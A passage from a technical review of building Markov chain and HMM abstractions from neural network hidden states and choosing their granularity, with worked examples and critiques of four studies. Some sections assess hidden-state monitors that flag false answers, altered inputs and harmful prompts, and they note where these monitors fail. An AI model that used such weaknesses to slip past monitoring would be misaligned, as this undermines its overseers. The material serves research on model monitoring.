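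For the merged process with cells A and B, the one-step matrix is

| From | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The matrix gives a probability of 1 × 0.18 = 0.18 of being in B again two steps after B. In the actual process, state 3 leads to states 1 and 2 with equal probability, and these return to state 3 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so the true probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50. The next table continues the comparison, with "counted" columns showing the values that counting would approach with unlimited data.

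| Steps k | A to B, from Pᵏ | A to B, counted | B to B, from Pᵏ | B to B, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.127 | 0.153 | 0.295 |
| Very many | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

The chain fails clearly at two steps. Fifty visits to B would be enough to detect the gap of 0.32, since the standard error of an estimate near 0.18 would be about 0.05. The first row agrees because the matrix comes from the same counts. The last row agrees because both columns approach the overall share of steps spent in B. Only the values of k in between are informative, and an analyst should choose them to match the time spans the chain will be used to predict.

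The check also works for longer histories if each state is a sequence of r cells. A second-order chain gets the two-step return to B right by construction, but it gives 0.055 for the three-step return, when the true value is 0.090.

Passing the check does not prove that a trace is first-order Markov. Suppose that bits come in blocks of three, where the first two are fair coin tosses and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two bits are then independent, so the chain passes for every k. But the first two bits in each block together determine the third, and the check misses this because it only compares states in pairs.

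### Adding history only where it helps

Using the same order for every state adds unnecessary contexts if only some states need history. In the merged process, cell B always leads to A, so the history before B doesn't matter. After A, the next cell depends on the number of steps since the last B. With a memory of up to ten steps, 11 contexts are enough, one for each possible position of the last B and one for ten As in a row. A tenth-order chain has 1,024 rows, one for each ten-step history, and only 144 of those histories can occur.

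*The Power of Amnesia* (Ron, Singer and Tishby, 1996) gives an algorithm that finds such contexts from data. It builds a suffix tree, starting from a root that represents no history and adding a longer context when there is strong evidence that the extra symbol changes the prediction. For clustered hidden states, the symbols would be the cluster names.

One common criterion multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two next-symbol distributions by how often the long context occurs, then compares this score with a threshold. The divergence is the extra log loss from using the short context where the long one is right. In the merged process, extending A to B A scores 0.040 nats, extending A A to B A A scores 0.0017, and extending A A A to B A A A scores 0.00003. A threshold of 0.001 would keep three steps of history after A. Weighting by frequency prevents the tree from growing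 on contexts that are distinctive but very rare.

Ron and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns the true distribution to within any chosen error, with high confidence, in time polynomial in the memory length and the number of states. They assume that a variable-memory automaton describes the source of the traces exactly, and that the user knows upper limits for its memory length and number of states. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

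Ron, Singer and Tishby (1993) report that, on English text, a variable-memory model with fewer than 3,000 states performed far better than fixed-memory models with a similar number of states. They considered fixed memory impractical even at a length of four.

In *Variable Length Markov Chains*, Bühlmann and Wyner (1999) studied the statistical properties of these models, which are high-order Markov chains with a wider choice of structures. That choice allows better predictions if the estimates are good. Bühlmann and Wyner show that a version of an older tree-building method recovers the smallest sufficient set of contexts as the data grow, even if the underlying model becomes more complex at the same time. The result holds in the limit, so it doesn't establish how many traces a particular network requires.

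A model checker can't always use a suffix tree directly. Suppose the tree has separate states for histories ending in A A B and B A B, but only one state for all histories ending in A. When B follows A, the state A isn't enough to determine whether the next state is A A B or B A B. Splitting some states solves this, and Ron and colleagues show that an equivalent automaton need not be much larger than the tree.

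### Merging histories that continue alike

State merging works in the opposite direction, starting from complete histories and discarding the differences that seem not to matter. In the prefix tree that Dong and colleagues build, each node represents the full history of a trace up to that point and stores the number of traces that pass through it. The unmerged tree reproduces the training traces exactly but does not generalise, which they describe as overfitting.

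Two nodes u and v are compatible if they end in the same cluster and if, for every possible continuation π,

|P(u, π) − P(v, π)| < √(6ε log F(u) / F(u)) + √(6ε log F(v) / F(v))

Here P(u, π) is the estimated probability that π follows u, F(u) is the number of visits to u, and ε is a setting that allows more merging at larger values. The right-hand side shrinks as visits accumulate, so two frequently visited nodes have to be more alike to merge than two rarely visited ones.

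In one illustration, 30 traces begin with b and 10 begin with b b. Of the 30, a third continue with a and the rest end. Of the 10, 6 continue with a and 4 with b. Merging the nodes for these two prefixes gives a node with 40 visits, 16 of which continue with a and 4 with b.

Dong and colleagues set ε to 64, following an earlier study. With natural logarithms, the limit for nodes with 30 and 10 visits is then about 16. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so these nodes would merge regardless of what followed them. Two equally common nodes would need about 14,700 visits each before any difference could prevent a merge. The largest training set in the experiments had 8,528 reviews, although visits add up as nodes merge. Applied as written, this setting would merge nearly all histories that end in the same cluster and leave something close to a first-order chain. The models should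 then grow whenever clusters are added, but the published ones don't always do so, so the software may apply the test differently. Either way, ε determines how much history the model keeps, and reporting only the number of clusters leaves out an important setting.

Merging can also represent dependencies that no fixed-length history can capture. If the future depends on whether a trace has visited A an even or odd number of times, the last r cells may not be enough to determine this, however large r is. A merged tree can have one set of states for even counts and another for odd counts, with loops between them.

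### Unseen states as memory

An HMM keeps its memory of the past in its unseen state. The merged process is exactly an HMM with three unseen states, two that emit A and one that emits B. No order-r chain over A and B can reproduce it, except approximately, because the chance of leaving A keeps changing slightly however long the process has stayed there.

With H unseen states and K symbols, an HMM has H(H − 1) free transition probabilities and H(K − 1) free emission probabilities. For 20 unseen states and 100 symbols, that is 2,360, compared with 9,900 for a first-order chain. If H is large enough, the HMM has more free probabilities than the chain. One of the combinations that Song and colleagues tried was 400 unseen states and 200 clusters, which gives about 239,000 for the HMM and 39,800 for the first-order chain.

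HMMs are also harder to fit. The Baum-Welch algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, so different starting values can produce different models from the same traces. Other training methods may also have difficulty. Ron and colleagues cite a proof that no method can train HMMs in general in time polynomial in the number of symbols, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

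### Clusters compared with variable-length chains

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková compared clustered hidden vectors with chains built directly from the input symbols. They ran a training sequence through an RNN with 16 hidden units and grouped the hidden vectors with k-means. For each cluster, they counted how often each symbol came next and applied a form of Laplace smoothing. They call the result a neural prediction machine. The network still computes the next hidden vector, and the cluster is used only to predict the next symbol, so the machine is not a finite Markov chain.

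One data set consisted of 10,000 changes in the activity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols, with the last 2,000 set aside for testing. The other came from an artificial language with nested structure, in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, so 1 2 2 must be followed by 4 4 3. No model with a finite memory can handle this nesting at every depth. All models could use up to 300 contexts or clusters, which limits a full fixed-order chain over four symbols to a memory of four steps (256 contexts).

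The loss in the table is the average log loss in base 4, so random guessing scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 0. Network results are averages of ten runs.

| Model | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length chain | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from an untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from a trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained network's own predictions | 0.14 | 0.52 |
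| Lowest achievable loss | not known | 0.477 |

On the laser data, variable-length chains beat fixed-order ones, and clusters from an untrained network did slightly better still. Tiňo and colleagues attribute this to contraction, which makes an untrained network with small weights place histories with the same ending close together. K-means therefore finds groups that resemble the contexts of a variable-length chain. It assigns more clusters to crowded regions, where many histories share a long ending, but does not take into account which symbols follow. Good predictions from clusters are therefore weak evidence that training created the states. Tiňo and colleagues recommend a variable-length chain and an untrained network as baselines.

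Training made a much larger difference on the nested language. After training, 20 to 140 clusters were enough for a loss of 0.51, and using more did not reduce the loss as it did in untrained networks. Variable-length chains and prediction machines with many contexts overfitted slightly despite the smoothing.

The trained networks' scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers checked performance on the test sequence throughout training and reported the settings that worked best. A more important limitation here is that the network itself carries history from one step to the next. A Markov chain over the same 140 clusters would have to predict the next cluster from the current one alone, and could do considerably worse.

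### Windows and partial scores

Two other settings look like history length but change something else. The first is a sliding window over the hidden vectors. Song and colleagues use windows of one, two or three steps. With a window of two, the first state covers vectors 1 and 2, and the next covers vectors 2 and 3. For a window of r steps, a first-order chain over these states is the same as an order-r chain over single cells if each state records the cell of every vector in its window, but not if the analyst first compresses the window into one point. In the ten-step trace, the pair 0.83, 0.12 averages 0.475 and the pair 0.21, 0.34 averages 0.275. Both averages fall in the lower half of the scale, so a partition of the averages puts the histories B A and A A into one state, even though they had to be kept apart in the merged process.

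The second is the part of a trace that a detector scores. To detect false answers, Song and colleagues give each abstract state a value that reflects how truthful the answers passing through it were, then average the values over the whole trace. In one example, a model claims that water vapor is denser than air, and the state at the word "denser" has a value of only 0.01. Averaging over just the last few states would give such a state more weight if it came near the end, and none if it came early. But the transition table would stay the same, so a first-order chain would remain first-order however many states were scored.

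## What happened when researchers varied the granularity

Four studies built Markov chains at several granularities and reported how each chain performed. Three of them appeared before 2025 and used recurrent networks or early open language models, so they are mainly of historical interest. The fourth appeared in a journal in July 2026 and used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A granularity tends to look better than it is when it is chosen and evaluated on the same examples, so it matters which data the researchers used for each step.

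### Adding clusters until the model agrees with the network

Dong and colleagues choose the number of clusters using only the training set, adding clusters until the model reaches the requested fidelity on that set or time runs out. The published scores come from a separate test set containing a fifth of each data set.

In one experiment, they requested 99% fidelity and allowed 400 seconds. They extracted models from two common kinds of RNN, the LSTM and the GRU, and measured how often each model agreed with its network on test data:

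| Task | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Film reviews, IMDB | 95.3% | 85.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 86.4% | 98.8% |

Every score is below the target, by as much as 13 points. Either the loop reached 99% agreement on the training data and that agreement did not carry over to other data, or the loop ran out of time first. The published scores are not enough to tell which happened.

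Agreement with the networks depended heavily on the treatment of transitions. An older method also clustered the hidden vectors but kept only the most frequent transitions, which gave a deterministic model. Over a range of cluster numbers, this model agreed with the Rotten Tomatoes networks on about 64% of test reviews and with the IMDB networks on 62%, while the probabilistic models reached 89% and 96%.

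Dong and colleagues also varied the number of clusters from 2 to 10 and tested how well the models could tell ordinary reviews from copies with small changes meant to make the network mislabel them. For each review, they used the extracted model to compute the probability of reaching the label the network had given, then divided it by the probability of reaching any other label. A changed review usually lies close to the boundary between labels, so its ratio should be low.

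| Clusters | States, IMDB | AUC, IMDB | States, Rotten Tomatoes | AUC, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.701 | 5 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 46 | 0.876 | 11 | 0.780 |
| 6 | 46 | 0.916 | 18 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 567 | 0.932 | 12 | 0.841 |
| 10 | 1,505 | 0.923 | 48 | 0.846 |

In the GRU experiments, the IMDB model with ten clusters had 1,505 states but only 3,730 training reviews, or about 2.5 per state. Fidelity on IMDB sometimes fell as the number of clusters grew, but clearly rose on the parentheses task. Dong and colleagues suspect that their merging algorithm failed to find a concise model of a complicated network. Estimation error could produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

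Detection on IMDB was best with eight clusters, at an AUC of 0.9323, and fell to 0.9228 with ten. The LSTM's AUC fell similarly, from 0.9274 to 0.9173. These drops are small enough that the peak at eight may be due to chance, since the standard error of an AUC near 0.93 is about 0.006 with about a thousand reviews of each kind. The improvement from two clusters to six is far too large to be due to chance.

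AUC followed the number of clusters more closely than the number of states. Going from four clusters to six raised the IMDB model's AUC by 0.04, although the model stayed at 46 states. On Rotten Tomatoes, AUC rose between six and eight clusters even though the number of states fell from 18 to 12. Dong and colleagues found no clear relation between AUC and fidelity, so a user who sets a high fidelity target for the loop won't necessarily get the best detector.

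The researchers report average AUCs of 0.85 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.93 for IMDB. These match the two networks' averages at the best number of clusters for each data set, which was ten for Rotten Tomatoes and eight for IMDB. The best setting was thus chosen and scored on the same test reviews. Since AUC changes little between eight and ten clusters, this probably inflated the result only slightly.

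### 180 settings for language models

Song and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for language models, which took more than 6,300 hours of computing. They varied the partition, the history length and the type of model:

| Partition | Model | PCA dimensions | Resolution | Other choices | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Chain | 3, 5, 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per axis | History of 1, 2 or 3 steps | 27 |
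| Grid | HMM | 3, 5, 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per axis | History of 1, 2 or 3 steps; 100, 200 or 400 unseen states | 81 |
| Clusters | Chain | 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 clusters | K-means or Gaussian mixture | 18 |
| Clusters | HMM | 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 clusters | K-means or Gaussian mixture; 100, 200 or 400 unseen states | 54 |

The smallest grid has 125 cells and the largest has 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion. Nearly all cells of the largest grids must be empty. One data set, for example, contains 11,484 texts. Even at 100 tokens each, their hidden states could occupy at most about 1.1 million cells, or about one in 9,000 of a grid with 10¹⁰ cells.

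The tasks were to recognise sentences rewritten in another style (such as Shakespearean English), inputs altered to mislead the model, and bad outputs. The bad outputs were false answers to TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions), programs that failed their tests, and poor summaries of code.

Before computing AUCs, Song and colleagues checked whether the transition probabilities along normal and abnormal traces differed significantly, using a threshold of p < 0.05. The AUC figures below cover only the settings that passed:

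| Task | Language model | Settings that passed | Mean AUC | Lowest and highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten sentences | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.50, 0.65 |
| Rewritten sentences | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.50, 0.85 |
| Altered inputs | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.50, 0.83 |
| Altered inputs | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.55, 0.71 |
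| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.52, 0.69 |
| Failed programs (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.52, 0.90 |
| Failed programs (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.54, 0.73 |
| Poor summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.53, 0.70 |
| Poor summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.62, 0.74 |

A typical setting was a weak detector, even after the filter had removed between a third and four fifths of the settings. Song and colleagues rank the settings by the same AUC that they report, so the highest values come from settings picked with hindsight. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. If all of them served as test cases and half the programs failed, the standard error of an AUC near 0.7 would be about 0.04, and the best of a hundred or more settings could beat the average by 0.1 through luck. The reported gap is 0.21,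 so luck is unlikely to explain all of it, but the winning setting would probably score lower on new problems.

### Very different sizes, similar scores

The number of states predicted little about performance on its own, since the five best settings for each task varied widely in size. For false answers with Alpaca, grids of 125 and 1,000 cells scored 0.71, as did 400 k-means clusters and a mixture of 600 Gaussians. For rewritten sentences with Llama2, a mixture of 200 Gaussians scored 0.85, while grids of 3,375 and about 760,000 cells each scored 0.83. On TL-CodeSum, 200 clusters did as well as a grid of 100,000 cells.

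Altered inputs were the exception. With Alpaca, the four best settings were all grids with at least 10¹⁰ nominal cells, scoring between 0.76 and 0.83. Song and colleagues suggest that grids imitate the model's transitions better. This matters here because the score for this task and for rewritten sentences is the average transition probability along the trace.

A simpler explanation may be that in a very fine grid, ordinary inputs repeat some transitions from the training data, while unusual inputs mostly make transitions that the chain has never recorded. The average transition probability would then measure how familiar an input is. It can detect unusual inputs well even if the individual probabilities are badly estimated, so a good detection score wouldn't show that the chain is a good model of the network.

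The same lists have no column for history length, but they contain some indirect evidence about its effect. Three of the best settings for altered inputs with Alpaca have the same grid and number of PCA dimensions, so they can only differ in history length. Their AUCs were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.76. For Llama2, three settings with identical grids had AUCs of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.71. History length therefore changed AUC by up to 0.09 in these cases, but the lists don't show which length scored best.

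### Quality measures that disagree

Song and colleagues also tested whether an analyst could predict detection performance from properties of the model itself. They computed 12 quality measures for the models and compared them with AUC. Six of the measures ignore the task labels, including:

- succinctness, which is how much the partition reduces the number of states and transitions
- coverage, which concerns how many states and transitions in the test data are missing from the model
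- sensitivity, which is how easily a small change in a hidden vector moves it to another abstract state
- stationary distribution entropy, which concerns the balance between predictable and random movement in the long run
- perplexity, which concerns how well the chain fits the traces

No setting was best on every metric. Keeping more PCA dimensions improved perplexity in nine of the ten combinations of task and language model, and coverage in eight, but it worsened sensitivity and stationary distribution entropy. K-means and Gaussian mixtures generally did better than grids on coverage and succinctness but worse on stationary distribution entropy.

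The result for PCA dimensions partly reflects the number of cells, because with ten intervals per axis, going from three dimensions to ten raises the nominal count from 1,000 to 10 billion. When the states were clusters, the number of dimensions and the number of states varied independently, but the published averages combine grid and cluster partitions.

The correlations with AUC also depended on the task. For succinctness, they ranged from −0.38 to 0.48. They were negative for rewritten sentences and altered inputs (though close to zero with Llama2) and positive for every kind of bad output (though close to zero for false answers with Alpaca). More compressed models therefore tended to be better at detecting bad outputs and somewhat worse at detecting unusual inputs, so no general rule for choosing the number of states would suit both purposes.

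Perplexity had the most consistent correlation of the six, from −0.08 to 0.90. Song and colleagues conclude that chains that imitate the language model well also tend to detect well. But if they used ordinary perplexity, which is lower for a better fit, a positive correlation would mean that worse-fitting chains were better detectors.

The reported values may instead be Kullback-Leibler divergences, since the researchers' description mentions that such a divergence is "often used" to compare the perplexity of normal and abnormal data. If so, a high value already means that the chain separates the two groups, which AUC also measures, and part of the correlation would follow from how the values are defined. Under either reading, the result is weak evidence that fidelity improves detection.

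The highest correlations, from 0.81 to 1.00, were for semantic preciseness, one of the six measures that use the labels. It compares the value stored for each abstract state, such as the average truthfulness of answers passing through it, with the values for the individual traces. The detector uses these stored values, so it makes sense that more precise ones give a better score.

Song and colleagues recommend that practitioners choose a setting by finding the measures that correlate with AUC and ranking the settings by them. For detecting bad outputs, they used preciseness, semantic entropy, succinctness and perplexity. Their ranking selected the best setting on all four coding tasks. On TruthfulQA with Llama2, it selected a grid of 125 cells with an AUC of 0.65, while the fifth-best setting had 0.68.

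This test is less independent than it looks, because the researchers chose the measures using AUCs from the same tasks. A fair test would choose the measures on some tasks and apply them to others. An analyst with enough labelled examples to compute preciseness could also compare AUCs directly on some of them.

### More states from fewer than 100 labelled answers

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, also used the hidden states of language models to detect false answers. They reduced each vector to 1,024 dimensions by default, divided the vectors into 250 abstract states, and fitted either plain Markov chains or an HMM with 100 unseen states. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 provided the labels by judging whether each answer was false.

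Zhu and colleagues varied the number of abstract states for Alpaca-13B, a language model, on TruthfulQA. Detection AUC rose as the number of states increased. K-means and Gaussian mixtures performed similarly below 150 clusters, but mixtures did notably better above that. Keeping more PCA dimensions also helped, up to about 1,024. Zhu and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra states to greater expressive power and mention that computing resources limit how many can be used. They do not report a point at which more states made detection worse.

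The default settings agree with what worked well in these tests, which used a language model and benchmark that also appear in the main results. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing the defaults. The published sweep did not include other language models or HaluEval, a second set of questions, so results on those provide a partial check. The HMM beat earlier methods by about 0.2 on TruthfulQA and about 0.1 on HaluEval.

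These are the AUCs for the two kinds of model. The first two columns cover four language models with 13 billion parameters, and the last covers two of them:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Trained on HaluEval, tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chains, grid | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Plain chains, mixture | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.68 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| HMM, grid | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.76 to 0.77 |
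| HMM, mixture | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.75 |

The HMM's lead depended strongly on the training data. With a mixture partition and training on TruthfulQA, it beat the plain chains by 0.12 for Alpaca and 0.15 for Llama2. With training on HaluEval instead, the lead was 0.03 for both. With a grid partition, the same change reduced the lead from almost 0.2 to about 0.1. Much of what the HMM learned was therefore specific to one collection of questions. The sweep over the number of states did not include a test like this, so the benefit of extra states might also shrink.

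With 82 labelled records, a tenth of TruthfulQA, the HMM scored 0.85 for Alpaca. Using 75% of the data raised this only to 0.89. Three other methods that read hidden states scored 0.65 to 0.67 with the smaller amount and 0.77 to 0.84 with the larger. It is surprising that 250 states worked at all with so little data, and how the detector uses them explains why they did.

### Why the two studies disagree about HMMs

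Song and colleagues found that the five best settings for each task all used plain Markov chains. Zhu and colleagues found that HMMs did better, and Derui Zhu and Lei Ma worked on both papers. Song and colleagues say the HMM did worse because its extra layer of states loses information, while Zhu and colleagues say that layer captures differences that the clusters miss. These explanations can't both be true in general.

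The detectors differ in ways that aren't clear from their names. To find false answers, Song and colleagues average the truthfulness values of the states in a trace. This score doesn't use the transition probabilities, and reordering the states would not change it.

Zhu and colleagues fit one plain Markov chain to true answers and another to false ones, then compute which chain makes a new trace more likely. With 250 states, each chain has 250 × 249 = 62,250 free transition probabilities, or 124,500 for the pair. If the 82 answers averaged 50 tokens each, they would provide only about 4,000 transitions for estimating all these probabilities. By the reasoning in the earlier sections, estimation error should be severe.

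Their HMM avoids most of this problem. They first fit its transitions and emissions without using the labels, then find the most likely sequence of unseen states for each labelled answer and count how often each state occurs in true and in false answers. The HMM's 34,800 free transition and emission probabilities are therefore fitted without labels, and only 198 further probabilities depend on them.

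When it scores a new answer, the detector assumes that each unseen state depends only on whether the answer is true or false, and not on the previous unseen state. The probability of a trace o₁, …, oₙ is then

P(o₁, …, oₙ | y) = ∏ₜ Σₛ P(s | y) P(oₜ | s)

where y is the label, s runs over the unseen states, and the product runs over the steps of the trace. The transitions of the HMM do not appear in this formula. They helped to define the unseen states during fitting, but they play no direct part in the score.

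For example, suppose unseen state 1 emits A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, while state 2 emits A with 0.2 and B with 0.8. State 1 makes up 70% of steps in true answers and 30% in false ones. The probability of A at any step is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 in a true answer and 0.41 in a false one. The trace A A B has probability 0.69² × 0.31 = 0.148 if the answer is true and 0.41² × 0.59 = 0.099 if it is false. The traces A B A and B A A have the same two probabilities.

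The detectors for false answers compare as follows:

| Detector | What it learns from the labels | Approximate number of values | Order of states affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain, Song and colleagues | Average truthfulness of each abstract state | 200 to 600 with clusters | No |
| Plain chains, Zhu and colleagues | Transition probabilities for true and for false answers | 124,500 | Yes |
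| HMM, Zhu and colleagues | Frequency of each unseen state in true and in false answers | 198 | No |

In both studies, the better detector learned a few hundred values from the labels and ignored the order of states. The apparent contradiction could therefore arise because the studies use the same names for different things. This would also explain how 250 states could work with so few labelled answers, since the HMM groups those states into 100 unseen states before it uses the labels.

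This explanation is untested. One could test it directly by applying the averaging method to the data and clusters of Zhu and colleagues. If the explanation is right, the plain chain should close much of the gap. The language models, the amounts of training data and the fitting of the HMMs also differed, and any of these could matter.

It also leaves out rewritten sentences and altered inputs, for which Song and colleagues do score transitions. Plain chains may have done better there because they assign zero probability to transitions that never occurred in training, which is a strong signal of an unusual input. An HMM can give some probability to a pair of clusters that never occurred in succession, so it may weaken that signal.

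### Eight to 64 states along selected directions

Wei and colleagues instead choose the directions before varying the number of states. They run PCA on a mix of safe and harmful examples and keep eight dimensions by default. The 640 examples are 256 safe and 64 harmful prompts, plus the same numbers of safe and harmful conversations. They fit k-means with 32 clusters to all the examples but count transitions only in the safe ones.

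Each state's safety value is the share of safe examples in its cluster. The detector adds the safety values of a trace's last three states to the probabilities of the transitions between them. A low total can therefore come from states common in harmful text or from transitions rare in safe text.

They varied the number of states and dimensions for one language model, Vicuna. These are the AUCs for prompts:

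| States | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.926 | 0.956 |
| 16 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

The three low values all occurred with few states and many dimensions. Wei and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions add noise and that more states can compensate by separating a wider range of concepts. This is the clearest sign in the four studies that the number of states and the number of dimensions should be chosen together.

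Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. K-means starts from random positions, and five runs with the default setting gave AUCs from 0.965 to 1.000 for the same language model, with a standard deviation of 0.017. Thirteen of the sixteen values in the table lie within that range. The default setting's AUC is 0.992 here, 0.983 in the main results and 0.996 in a test of different training set sizes. The 0.006 advantage of 64 states over 32 is therefore too small to justify choosing 64.

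The near-perfect scores also make the comparison less informative, because when almost every setting separates the test examples, finer models have little room to outscore coarser ones. In both the training and test sets, the safe examples come from one collection and the harmful examples from another, so a detector could use differences in style between the collections as well as differences in safety.

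The scores in the sweep also came from these test examples. There is little sign that Wei and colleagues used them to pick the best-scoring setting, since 32 states with two dimensions did better than the default. They also tested the default on other collections, with a threshold chosen on the training data. Across six language models, it recognised 87% of harmful inputs and accepted 97% of ordinary ones. These results are a better indication of real performance than the AUCs in the sweep, but they cover only one granularity, and a coarser or finer model might have carried over better or worse.

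Other choices, such as the layer the vectors come from, had larger effects than the number of states. No partition can recover information that the vectors do not contain. Taking vectors from the first layer instead of the middle one reduced the AUC for prompts from 0.975 to 0.632, averaged over the six language models. For Llama, even moving from the middle layer to one a quarter of the way through the network reduced it from 0.996 to 0.500, which is chance.

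The transitions added useful information in this detector. For prompts, the safety values of states alone gave an average AUC of 0.920, transition probabilities alone gave 0.865, and the two combined gave 0.975. The model's small size may have helped, because it left few transition probabilities to estimate. The full table has 992 free probabilities with 32 states and 4,032 with 64, compared with 359,400 for a chain with 600 states.

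Wei and colleagues also compared their method with a general-purpose chain in the style of Song and colleagues. Wei's method recognised 81% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a separate collection, while the general-purpose chain recognised 21%. Wei's method also accepted more ordinary prompts, 97% compared with 87%. This suggests that a small number of states can be enough when the dimensions suit the task. However, the methods differ in their training data as well as their dimensions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of granularity.

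### Detection scores and model-checked probabilities

Nearly all of these results are about detection, and a detector's AUC depends only on how it ranks examples. Suppose three groups of runs fail with probabilities 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, and a chain estimates these as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The ranking is correct, so the chain has the same AUC as one with the true probabilities. But if the requirement is a failure probability below 0.05, a model checker using this chain would approve all three groups, although two of them violate the requirement.

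Dong and colleagues came closest to testing such probabilities. They measured fidelity on labels and used a model checker to compute the probability of each label. One film review, for example, received 0.8463 for "positive". An analyst could check that figure by collecting the test reviews whose traces end in the same state and counting how often the network labels them positive. None of the four studies checked the accuracy of its probabilities this way, at any granularity.

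The granularity that works best for detection may be a poor choice for estimating reachability probabilities. A grid with 10¹⁰ cells can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but most of its visited states are likely to have only one or two recorded outgoing transitions. The estimates would then mostly reflect which transitions happened to occur in the training data.

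## Why fidelity can rise without a better model

A finer chain can score higher than a coarser one without describing the network any better. This can happen because the higher score is mathematically guaranteed or because the analyst has changed what the score measures. A quick comparison reveals most of these false gains.

### Splitting cells on the same data

Mutual information measures how much a cell reveals about an output, such as a label or the next token. It is the average reduction in log loss from knowing the cell. Suppose that an analyst splits some cells of a partition, and let C be the coarse cell, F the fine cell and Y the output. Since F determines C,

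I(F; Y) = I(C; Y) + I(F; Y | C) ≥ I(C; Y)

The last term is the information F adds once C is known, and it can't be negative. This holds for the frequencies in any data set, so splitting cells never lowers the information measured on that data, even when the split is pointless.

Accuracy behaves the same way if each cell predicts its most common label. A cell with six positive and four negative reviews labels six correctly. If a split puts four positive reviews and one negative in one half, and two positive and three negative in the other, the two halves together label seven correctly.

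Splitting the cells at random shows how much a meaningless refinement gains. With L possible outputs and N examples, each extra cell adds about (L − 1)/(2N) nats on average. For two labels and 1,000 reviews, randomly splitting 10 cells into 100 would add about 90/2,000, or 0.045 nats. A refinement based on the positions of the vectors is meaningful only if it gains clearly more than that.

The inequality doesn't apply to k-means with one more cluster, because the new clusters are not splits of the old ones. Take four hidden values, 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, where the network labels the lower two negative and the upper two positive. With K = 2, k-means groups them as {0, 0.4} and {0.6, 1}, which separates the labels perfectly and gives 0.69 nats of information about the label. With K = 3, the best grouping is {0}, {0.4, 0.6} and {1}. The middle cluster mixes the labels, and the information falls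 to 0.35 nats. The same effect could also have contributed to the dips in fidelity that Dong and colleagues saw on IMDB.

### Dependence that arises by chance

If successive states are independent, the current state carries no information about the next one. The measured information will still be above zero, because the frequencies in a finite sample never match the true probabilities exactly. In large samples, 2n times the measured information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (K − 1)² degrees of freedom, whose mean is also (K − 1)². The average is therefore

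(K − 1)²/(2n) nats

The numerator is the number of probabilities a Markov chain has to fit, K(K − 1), minus the K − 1 for a model that ignores the current state.

The next table gives the result for 10,000 transitions. The last column comes from a more exact calculation, which assumes equally likely states and treats the counts as Poisson variables.

| States K | Expected count per transition | Formula | More exact value |
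|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.98 | 1.53 |

With 50 states, the chain appears to lower perplexity by about 11% on its own training data, although the data contain nothing to predict. The formula becomes unreliable once the expected count per transition approaches one. Real traces visit some states far more than others, so the counts for rare transitions approach one before the average count does.

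Shuffling the traces gives a baseline that doesn't depend on the formula. The analyst puts the states in random order, recomputes the information, and repeats this many times. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each state but destroys any effect of order.

The ten-step trace from the first section, A A B A B B A A B A, is short enough to check every order. Its measured information is 0.063 nats. The 210 possible arrangements of its six As and four Bs average 0.073 nats, and 75 of them score at least as high as the original. The trace's transition table, which gives a probability of 0.75 for moving from B to A, is therefore no evidence that order matters.

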